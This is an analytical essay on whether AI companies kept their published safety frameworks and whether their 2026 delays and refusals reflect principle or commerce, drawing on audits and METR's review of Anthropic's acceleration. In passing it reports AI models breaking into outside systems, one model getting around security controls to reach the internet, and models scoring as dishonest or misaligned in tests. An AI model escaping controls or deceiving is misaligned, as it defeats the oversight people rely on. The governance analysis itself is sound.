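The case against xAI is the simplest because its rule set a numerical limit. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. As with comparators in court, the exemption would also deserve more weight if xAI had announced it before it had a model that needed it. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored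 49%, just under the limit.

Whether Google kept to its framework depends on what it did in private. The framework requires a new safety evaluation when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing ones applied. When asked again, it said it had also done additional evaluations, which showed that launching the updated version was safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later with separate safety documentation, and the Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model.

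If Google did the additional evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its rule but failed to say so, as may also be true of companies that scored zero in the White House study. Its two answers are compatible. But if Google had run new tests on the updated version, it would obviously have mentioned them when first asked, so the order of its answers counts slightly against it.

OpenAI's dispute is about the wording of its safety framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, the framework required safeguards against such a model itself pursuing harmful goals, and OpenAI hadn't fully introduced them. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It said the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these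 safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both found no ambiguity in the framework.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it is troubling, because a safeguard that applies only above a threshold of independence will never apply if the company can't measure independence and treats unmeasured models as below the threshold. Anthropic faced similar uncertainty about biological weapons in May 2025 and treated its model as above the threshold.

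Such breaches can now be illegal under Senate Bill 53, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is too small to make much difference to a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Four tests for a revised rule

A company that never revised its safety rules would end up following bad ones, so outsiders need a way to tell a principled revision from an abandoned principle. Four questions help:

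1. Did the company say beforehand what would justify a change?
2. Did it announce the change before the old rule would have stopped it from doing anything?
3. Does the new reason also fit the company's past decisions?
4. Does the new rule still forbid anything the company wants to do?

A company that states in advance its grounds for changing a rule can't invent them when the rule becomes hard to keep. Anthropic does only moderately well here. In 2023 it said it expected to revise the policy as it learned more, so Karnofsky's complaint about design flaws is the sort of reason it had told people to expect. But it had also rejected the behaviour of rivals as an excuse, and it didn't add an exception for them until October 2024. The exception applied only if a rival had crossed a dangerous threshold or was about to. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, where it paused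 while others carried on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". So it rewrote the rule because it expected to need an exception, without having used the one it had.

One test is whether a company changes a rule before the rule applies to it. If it loosens a rule while holding a model that the rule would block, the model is probably the reason. Anthropic said it made the changes in version 3.0 before it reached the higher levels. This appears to be true, but only narrowly. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". (METR has examined that claim.) Crossing this threshold would have required a written safety case, not a pause, and Anthropic published a report on much the same risks anyway. The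 more demanding requirements applied at higher thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach within two years. Anthropic therefore passes this test on version 3.0, though it could foresee having to meet those requirements. It does worse on its security standard, which it narrowed eight days before having to meet it.

If pausing alone is pointless while rivals carry on, it was also pointless in 2023, when Anthropic already had several strong rivals and made the promise anyway. Karnofsky accepts this, which is why he calls the original promise a mistake. The third-level safeguards are harder to reconcile with this reasoning, because Anthropic introduced them in 2025 without waiting for its rivals and still promises to keep them whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's explanation is that it could build those safeguards alone at a reasonable cost, but expects that it couldn't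 do the same with the next ones. This is consistent, and it shows that Anthropic's commitment to its principle extends to safeguards that lose it money and customers, but not to ones that would make it fall behind.

The new reason should apply to other decisions too. Williams and Freund argued in early 2026 that a company which blames a collective action problem should campaign hard for regulation that binds everyone, and that Anthropic wasn't doing enough. By November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or independent organisations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

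A new rule can show that a company acts on principle only if it forbids something the company wants to do. The table compares how three versions of Anthropic's policy apply when the company lacks adequate safeguards for a model powerful enough to double the pace of AI progress.

| Anthropic's rivals | 2023 policy | October 2024 to February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None is close behind | Pause | Pause | Delay until the safeguards are adequate or the lead is gone |
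| Some are close, and all have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| Some are close, and at least one has weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Pause, or lower the safeguards and press the government to act | May continue, if it publishes its reasons and the board and the trust approve |

The last row is the most realistic case and the one in which Anthropic would be under the most commercial pressure to continue, yet version 3.0 requires only disclosure and a vote there. The first two rows forbid something Anthropic would want to do, but only if Anthropic judges that it has "clear evidence" of its lead in the first case or "strong evidence" about every rival's safeguards in the second. Anthropic also defines how powerful a model has to be before any of this applies, and it revised that definition in April and again in July 2026. Under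 the July version, a model that greatly speeds up research doesn't count if something else keeps overall progress at its usual pace. Anthropic says this threshold has been hard to define, and the repeated changes support that.

The new policy does forbid a few smaller things. Anthropic can't remove its biological-weapons safeguards to please customers whose harmless requests those safeguards block, and it can't keep quiet about a risk it considers high.

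Anthropic has also added a sentence saying it would strongly consider a pause in cases the policy doesn't cover. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one by six weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, classes the company's measures as voluntary actions, so version 3.0 of the policy doesn't seem to have required the delay. His successor could decide against the next delay without breaking the policy or having to change it.

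## Do costly acts of restraint show that AI companies meant what they said?

Anthropic's policy did not require it to delay its next model in November 2026, so an outsider can't explain the delay by comparing it with the policy. They can still ask what Anthropic gave up by delaying, and whether an insincere company would have given up as much. The same questions apply to five earlier decisions by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

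### Two chatbots that stayed in the lab

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. The company said it did not want to speed up progress in AI, and was launching Claude now that publicly available systems had nearly caught up. Waiting had probably been expensive, because OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, which became the best-known AI product in the world.

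CSET's paper on costly signals praised Anthropic's decision to wait and treated the revenue it gave up as an installment cost. Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, co-wrote the paper. According to the New York Times, Sam Altman complained to her that it criticised OpenAI while praising a rival, and told colleagues by email that it was dangerous for OpenAI while US regulators were investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work, and later said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. She had nothing obvious to gain by praising Anthropic, which makes the paper's opinion somewhat more credible, but the paper isn't first-hand evidence of why Anthropic waited.

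METR has also mentioned an unreleased model from 2022. If that model was the early Claude, the mention supports Anthropic's claim that it existed, though METR isn't a separate source if it heard about the model from Anthropic. A research paper about a chat assistant, which Anthropic published in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared, also supports the claim. But neither the mention nor the paper shows that the assistant was ready to sell, or that a young company had the chips and staff to sell it.

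The timing counts in Anthropic's favour. It explained only later, in 2023, why it had waited, so it got little public credit during the months when waiting hurt it most. A wish for publicity therefore better explains why Anthropic told the story than why it made the decision.

Google also held back a chatbot in 2022, called LaMDA. It warned publicly that LaMDA could give false or offensive answers, and opened only a small test. In December 2022 CNBC reported that Google's managers had told staff that such mistakes would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, the same month as Claude. Its caution seems to have ended when waiting became the bigger commercial risk. Anthropic's published reason for waiting also stopped applying when ChatGPT launched, because Claude could no longer start a race that had already begun. Claude's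 launch date therefore fits the reason Anthropic gave, but would also fit a motive like Google's.

### Three refusals in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not broadly release its new model Claude Mythos Preview. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* reports the company's explanation that the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a consortium including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation so that they could fix flaws before attackers obtained a similar model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Anthropic, cites Reuters for Amodei's claim that holding back the company's Mythos models "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

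Reason points out that the decision also made Anthropic look responsible and slowed down rivals who wanted to copy the model. A shortage of chips could also explain it, as with the hypothetical company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's prospectus, the blogger thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. That shows how much computing power Anthropic wants, but not that a shortage kept Mythos Preview off the market in April.

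Anthropic's later releases are more informative. In June it released Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, to the public. In November it launched Fable 5.2 for everyone but offered Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it had vetted. If the two cost about the same to run, a chip shortage can't easily explain why Anthropic still restricts one of them. A shortage could explain the wait from April to June, though, since Anthropic might have gained both more chips and better safeguards in those two months.

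Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February is better evidence of principle. Amodei's published reasons were that AI can turn commercially available data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", and that current models are "not reliable enough" to choose and attack targets without human involvement. He published these reasons two days after Pete Hegseth threatened the company, so he knew that refusing would be costly, though not how costly. The contract was worth up to $200 million, and the boycott Hegseth then ordered put Anthropic's business with every military contractor at risk.

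The refusal may also have pleased Anthropic's customers and staff, and a weapon that malfunctioned would have been a commercial disaster. Fear of a malfunction doesn't explain the limit on surveillance, since analysing data that the government can legally buy would probably have exposed Anthropic to little legal risk. A company that stages a sacrifice can choose its size, but Hegseth chose the size of this one, and Anthropic could have avoided it by giving up two limits in a contract. The refusal evidently didn't ruin Anthropic, which investors valued at about $1.5 trillion nine months later, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*, but nobody could have been sure of that in February. The principle is narrow, however, as Reason notes, because Anthropic remained willing to help with most other military work.

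OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI gave up the launch while it was competing for customers and investors. But customers don't want software that does things they haven't authorised, so a company that cared only about sales might have done the same.

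The natural comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched the same month. In one of OpenAI's safety tests, 3.4% of Astra's outcomes were misaligned, compared with 18.8% for an earlier model. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor but still launched it, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. So OpenAI accepted a risk that few customers would notice, while withholding a model with faults that would be obvious to them immediately. That fits the commercial explanation slightly better, although the withheld model may have been much more dangerous.

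Keeping a model from customers is also less of a sacrifice than it seems if the company can still use the model for its own research. Freedom Bunker mentions reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more capable than anything they sell. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) says that Anthropic has limited the internal use of one such model while it does more tests. This is a greater sacrifice because it slows the company's own work.

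Better evidence about all five decisions probably exists inside the companies.

| Decision | Self-serving explanation | Evidence that would help separate it from the published reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022 | The company wasn't ready to sell it | Sales plans and chip budgets from 2022 |
| Google holds back LaMDA, 2022 | Mistakes would damage Google's reputation | Managers' discussions from before ChatGPT's launch |
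| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | It had too few chips | Dates when new chips arrived and when the safeguards passed their tests |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Refusing would attract customers and staff | Forecasts of the effect on business, made before 26 February |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Customers would complain about it | Results for both Astra models on the same safety tests |

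### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required better alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and better security than the company had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

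He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, or 13 weeks, a six-week delay would take away 46% of its lead. But according to Rojas, Amodei says in a footnote that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. If they recover two weeks, the loss falls to 31%. Meanwhile, Google kept releasing models, including four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

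The delay doesn't take any existing product off sale, and Anthropic had launched two new models three weeks before announcing it. So the company is giving up future revenue, which outsiders can't easily measure. They also can't check whether the company could have started in November. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Others accused Anthropic of missing a deadline and calling that restraint.

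A fake delay would be hard to keep secret because many employees would know the original schedule, and another reader expected one of them to expose a lie. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work in recent months, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they come mainly from the teams that build its models. An ordinary gap between training runs wouldn't explain moving them indefinitely. But Amodei announced the transfers and the delay together in an essay promoting new laws, so they aren't independent evidence of principle.

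Even if the delay is real, part of the published reason is commercial. Model weights are Anthropic's most valuable property, and any company would want to stop a rival from stealing them. Anthropic gave nearly the same reason in its share prospectus in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company disclosed it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of "model weights and intellectual property". This is probably the same delay, though the reports don't confirm it. If so, Amodei added alignment to the explanation a month later, for an audience that cares more about it.

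The prospectus also contains some evidence in the company's favour, because it warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors. The company had little reason to advertise this to potential investors, and false statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. The warning isn't conclusive, because companies list almost every imaginable risk in a prospectus, and Anthropic's list ran to about 94 pages. Thezvi concluded from the document that the company was playing down its willingness to pay for safety and wouldn't slow down alone. Anthropic then announced that it was slowing down alone, at least for six weeks.

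Anthropic's delay, unlike OpenAI's, did not follow an incident. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one got around its security controls and reached the internet. Almost any company would stop after that, if only to satisfy regulators. Anthropic was under different pressure. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public, and that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. An expedient company might delay a model to win such people back.

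Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build more capable ones, but Amodei wants Congress to require all AI companies to wait 60 to 90 days. His argument about collective action explains the difference, since a long wait hurts a company less when its rivals must wait too. But so far Anthropic has adopted only the shorter wait, which requires less sacrifice.

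Better evidence should come in January, especially if Anthropic first publishes the standard it is trying to reach. Outsiders could then see whether it extends the delay if it falls short, even while Google keeps releasing new models.

### What one day's share price can show

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced a delay in training its latest AI model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had made its stock market debut 11 days earlier, on 19 November. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) puts the gain in the company's value at $190 billion.

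If the announcement caused that rise in the share price, the delay was not a sacrifice for shareholders. An insincere company would gladly have delayed too, so the delay would be little better than a press release as evidence of principle. But what matters is the benefit Anthropic expected when it made the decision. It can't have known how the shares would react, and if the prospectus describes the same delay, Anthropic decided before it had a share price.

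There were several other reasons for the shares to rise that day:

- **AI shares were recovering from a slump.** Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.35%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks* reports that Anthropic had fallen below its offer price of $83 the week before, which probably attracted bargain hunters.
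- **Some funds had to buy the shares.** MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading. Funds that track those indexes buy new members automatically.
- **Reuters published other news about Anthropic.** It reported that the company had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Shares in the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike rose 10.1% and 8.3%.

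If the prospectus had disclosed the delay, careful investors already knew about it, although the essay contained plenty that was new.

Anthropic's shares move a lot anyway. They had risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, before Amodei said anything, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Three days after the announcement they rose by as much as 10% again, as The Standard's *Wall Street ends mixed after US senators grill Nvidia CEO* reports. Economists who study such events subtract the market's movement and compare what remains with the share's normal fluctuations. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45% on the day of the announcement, which leaves about 14.4 percentage points. The shares had traded for only seven days, too short a time to establish their normal fluctuations. If the standard deviation were 8 points a day, the 95% range for the effect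 of all that day's news about Anthropic would run from about −1 to +30 points, and the effect of the delay alone would be even less certain.

A single day's price would also fail to reveal most plausible costs. Thezvi gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter as $16.8 billion, or roughly $7.8 billion for six weeks. Even if the delay wiped out all of that, the loss would be about 0.6% of the $1.23 trillion the company was worth the day before, and ordinary fluctuations would hide it. The price might reflect investors' fear that Anthropic would fall permanently behind, and they evidently had little such fear, but Amodei claimed only that the delay was substantial.

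### Are the warnings marketing?

The argument over the delay is part of a wider one about why AI companies warn that their own products could be catastrophic. In September Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace and more outside testing. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) asked what they had to gain when congressional elections were approaching and both companies hoped to sell shares.

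Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, thought the companies were trying to attract investors. He argued that by presenting themselves as the safest choice, they were creating a barrier to smaller competitors and "using the safety as the reason". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction distracted from present dangers, such as the military use of AI. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, noted that the companies proposed to choose their own evaluators rather than asking for more oversight from that centre.

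Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, made nearly the opposite complaint to Shoker's. He believes AI could kill everyone, and he feared that the companies were using such talk to "dissipate and redirect" public pressure for stronger action. The companies replied that Anthropic had called for regulation for years and that OpenAI had just paused training.

Two experts interviewed by Tom's Hardware described mixed motives. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thought many of the companies' views on safety were "very genuinely held", but warned against letting them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, found it suspicious that they wanted to slow down just as cheaper Chinese models were taking their business. She thought they had both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety".

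Critics who suspect that a company is seeking favourable regulation can compare the laws it requests with the laws that would suit it best. Amodei's call for mandatory testing partly answers Stosz. Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey federal law. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would probably ask for one weak national rule and immunity from lawsuits.

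Amodei's proposed waiting period is more ambiguous. It would delay whichever company was ahead, which would hurt Anthropic when it led and help it when it fell behind. A start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker objected that only large companies could afford the lawyers such rules would require. That is a fair worry about almost any regulation, but it doesn't show why Amodei wants this one.

### Scott Alexander's defence of the companies

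On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the marketing theories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first, he cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He also cites the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people who gave up money to speak out. Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, probably giving up millions.

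This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the danger to sell software. It doesn't establish that outsiders are "just as concerned", since Alexander's survey figures include no comparison with company employees. A company can also use a true warning as a pretext, just as the corrupt Chancellor could cite accurate obesity figures. Alexander's own witnesses suspect this. Coxon said that Anthropic was "gambling with our lives", and Kokotajlo is one of the sceptics quoted by Associated Press. Their testimony supports the companies' claims about the danger, but not the companies' good faith in responding to it.

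Alexander's second reason is stronger evidence of sincerity. Amodei took part in a debate about the risk of superintelligent AI in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence and that governments should regulate it. Elon Musk gave similar warnings in 2014. All three spoke too early to have been trying to impress investors in 2026.

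But old beliefs don't explain why the companies' warnings became so much stronger that September. Loke suspects that Chinese competition was the reason. A sincere company also had new reasons for alarm, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed between July and September that their AI models had broken into outside systems. Both explanations fit the timing. Fear and ambition can also coexist from the start, as they did for Altman, who predicted in June 2015 that AI would most likely destroy the world, but that people would build some great companies first. Alexander notes that some people consider this a joke, though he doesn't.

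The strength of Alexander's third reason depends on which plot he means. Telling the government that your product may kill everyone is a risky way to win favourable rules. President Trump called such warnings a hoax, and his adviser David Sacks argued that if Amodei really believed them, he should not be running Anthropic. The warnings look less foolish as a way to impress investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, two months after Amodei called for slowing down. Rolfes, who thinks the warnings are a commercial strategy, called it "genius". Even a foolish plot is possible, since companies often pursue foolish strategies. A company can also benefit from a sincere warning without any plot, because its communications team only has to notice that the warning helps.

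### From a sincere fear to a principled decision

Alexander's evidence makes it hard to believe that these leaders are faking their fear, but it is much less useful for judging what their companies did. Suppose it raises an outsider's confidence that Amodei is sincere from 80% to 95%, and that 60% of sincere chief executives in his position, but no insincere ones, would have delayed the model because of the danger alone. The chance that the November delay was principled then rises from 48% to 57%. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about the reason for the delay, which more evidence of his sincerity can't settle.

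The same fear can also justify opposite decisions. One reader of StanislavKrym's post imagined a leader who thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well if his own company builds it quickly, but only 60% if anyone else does. That leader would think stopping alone was a mistake. Amodei similarly justifies founding Anthropic by arguing that a careful company at the front of the field can make the whole industry safer. Someone who believes this could sincerely cite safety as a reason for delaying a model, launching one or selling $81 billion of shares.

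Amodei also says that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. In a response to the essay, thezvi is less sure. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because circumstances leave it little choice, in ways outsiders can't easily see. That seems about right for the decisions discussed here. The Pentagon refusal is the clearest case of Anthropic accepting such harm.

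An organisation can also ignore the sincere fears of the people inside it. Amodei worked on safety at OpenAI in 2017 and was already worried about a race between companies. Alexander says that Amodei led a faction that put safety first, that Greg Brockman led one that put business first, and that Brockman usually won. Amodei's beliefs would therefore usually have been the wrong explanation for OpenAI's decisions in those years.

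## What can auditors, inspectors and regulators establish?

Most of the evidence that could settle doubts about these decisions, such as launch plans, chip budgets and test results, is on the companies' own computers. The public can't see it, but auditors, inspectors and regulators sometimes can.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described what auditors, inspectors and regulators need. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes its reasons has done only part of this. Reporters can ask about those reasons, but the company doesn't have to answer, and it usually faces no consequences if its answers are poor.

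An auditor can ask for documents and refuse to sign her report until she has seen them. She usually can't impose consequences herself, so any consequences depend on whether regulators, investors or customers act on what she finds.

### How far an audit reaches

An auditor examining the hypothetical company that was short of chips when it withheld a dangerous model could establish more about some claims than about others.

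| Kind of claim | Example | What the auditor can do | What could still mislead her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The model broke into networks during testing | Repeat the tests | The company gives her a different version of the model |
| Compliance with a procedure | The company followed its safety framework | Compare the framework with the records of each step | Staff completed some steps only on paper |
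| Order of events | Managers saw the test results before they decided | Check the dates of files, messages and calendar entries | Managers had already decided by telephone |
| Motive | The danger was why the company withheld the model | Infer it from the other evidence and from interviews | Another motive would have left the same records |

She can look for evidence of what the company would have done in other circumstances, although she can't measure a motive. The launch calendar is a good place to start. Suppose it shows that the company planned to launch in March, when it expected its chips, and that the day after the testers reported, it moved the launch to September. If 60% of principled companies and 10% of expedient ones would have a calendar like this (again, invented figures), finding it raises the probability that the company is principled from 50% to 86%. A launch date that moved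 every time the chip supplier changed its delivery date would lower that probability.

An audit can therefore add a lot, even though it provides only indirect evidence of motive. But somebody has to ask the auditor to look for that evidence. People who audit AI companies mostly want to know whether the models are safe, and may see no need to read the sales department's files.

### Four levels of assurance

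*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to verify AI companies' claims about safety and security. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses unreleased models. The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence a reader can place in the result.

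| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit covers | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| 2 | More confidential information, and less on the company's word | Risks across the company | It is a near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions than at level 2 | A fuller range of systems, procedures and risks | No |
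| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | The full range of systems, procedures and risks | No |

Auditors need more access for audits at a higher level or with a broader scope. This access can include the inner workings of models, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Computing records would show whether the company had enough chips to launch, and governance records might show who made the decision and when. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only a few of the auditors, at its own offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

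Only the fourth level would satisfy someone who suspects a pretext, and nobody can carry out such an audit yet. At the lower levels, an auditor has to partly trust that the company isn't hiding the most important files.

Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted the paper's proposals, which is a reason to look carefully at how much their audits can establish.

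### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps to build the next, people will have less and less time to check that a new model is safe before the company uses it to develop its successor.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of its access, which METR called unprecedented. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR interviewed about 15 key employees, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information because it considered it too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting data for METR,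 analysing it and commenting on the work.

On 5 November METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence it could publish was Anthropic's index of test scores, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

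METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training hadn't caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that 80% of the acceleration came from using AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of that increase, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the most capable internal model thought on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Outside reviewers are useful here because a company writing its own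 report can choose whichever figure suits it.

The philosopher Toby Ord disputed the estimate. As Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, he argued that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that, he found a pace only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted, so readers can't check whether he is right. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result using public data but ended up convinced, which gives METR some support. All these calculations depend on tasks that are easy to grade, and nobody knows whether messier work has sped up as much.

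### A threshold that Anthropic said it had not reached

The result mattered for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe it had reached this threshold and that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described its report as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

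METR also reviewed the August risk report, comparing the public version with a private one and with other confidential data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

An estimate of 1.97 is less than a factor of 2, but it is so uncertain that the true figure could easily be on either side. Someone who read only the public report wouldn't have known how close the estimate was to 2. Anthropic had an interest in staying below that threshold, because it planned to have much stronger security and closer monitoring in place by the time it got there. Holden Karnofsky had described similar pressure under the old policy.

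Timing may explain part of the difference, because METR's main estimate included three unreleased models, one of which Anthropic finished training in September or October, after the August report. But timing can't explain all of it, because METR's criticism was about the acceleration already under way in August.

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic later conceded in an IPO filing that it had crossed the threshold, given its current pace and what it expected from its next models. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications but did not commit to any particular response.

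METR therefore gave outsiders better information about the pace of progress and about whether Anthropic had reached a threshold in its own policy. It did not establish why Anthropic chose the wording it used in August. Anthropic may have been honestly unsure about the estimate, reluctant to trigger the new requirements, or both. Earlier drafts of the report, with the comments on them, would be better evidence of its reasons than more test scores would.

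METR had criticised Anthropic before. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May, using some confidential material, and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. So METR has been willing to contradict the company that gives it access, at least on technical questions.

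### What the redactions leave to trust

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. Their agreement let METR publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

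This rule is useful because it lets readers distinguish a report with minor cuts from one that has lost most of its evidence, but it doesn't reveal what the missing evidence was.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger. OpenAI gave much the same two motives for keeping GPT-4's details secret. As in that case, either motive alone might have been enough to lead to the decision.

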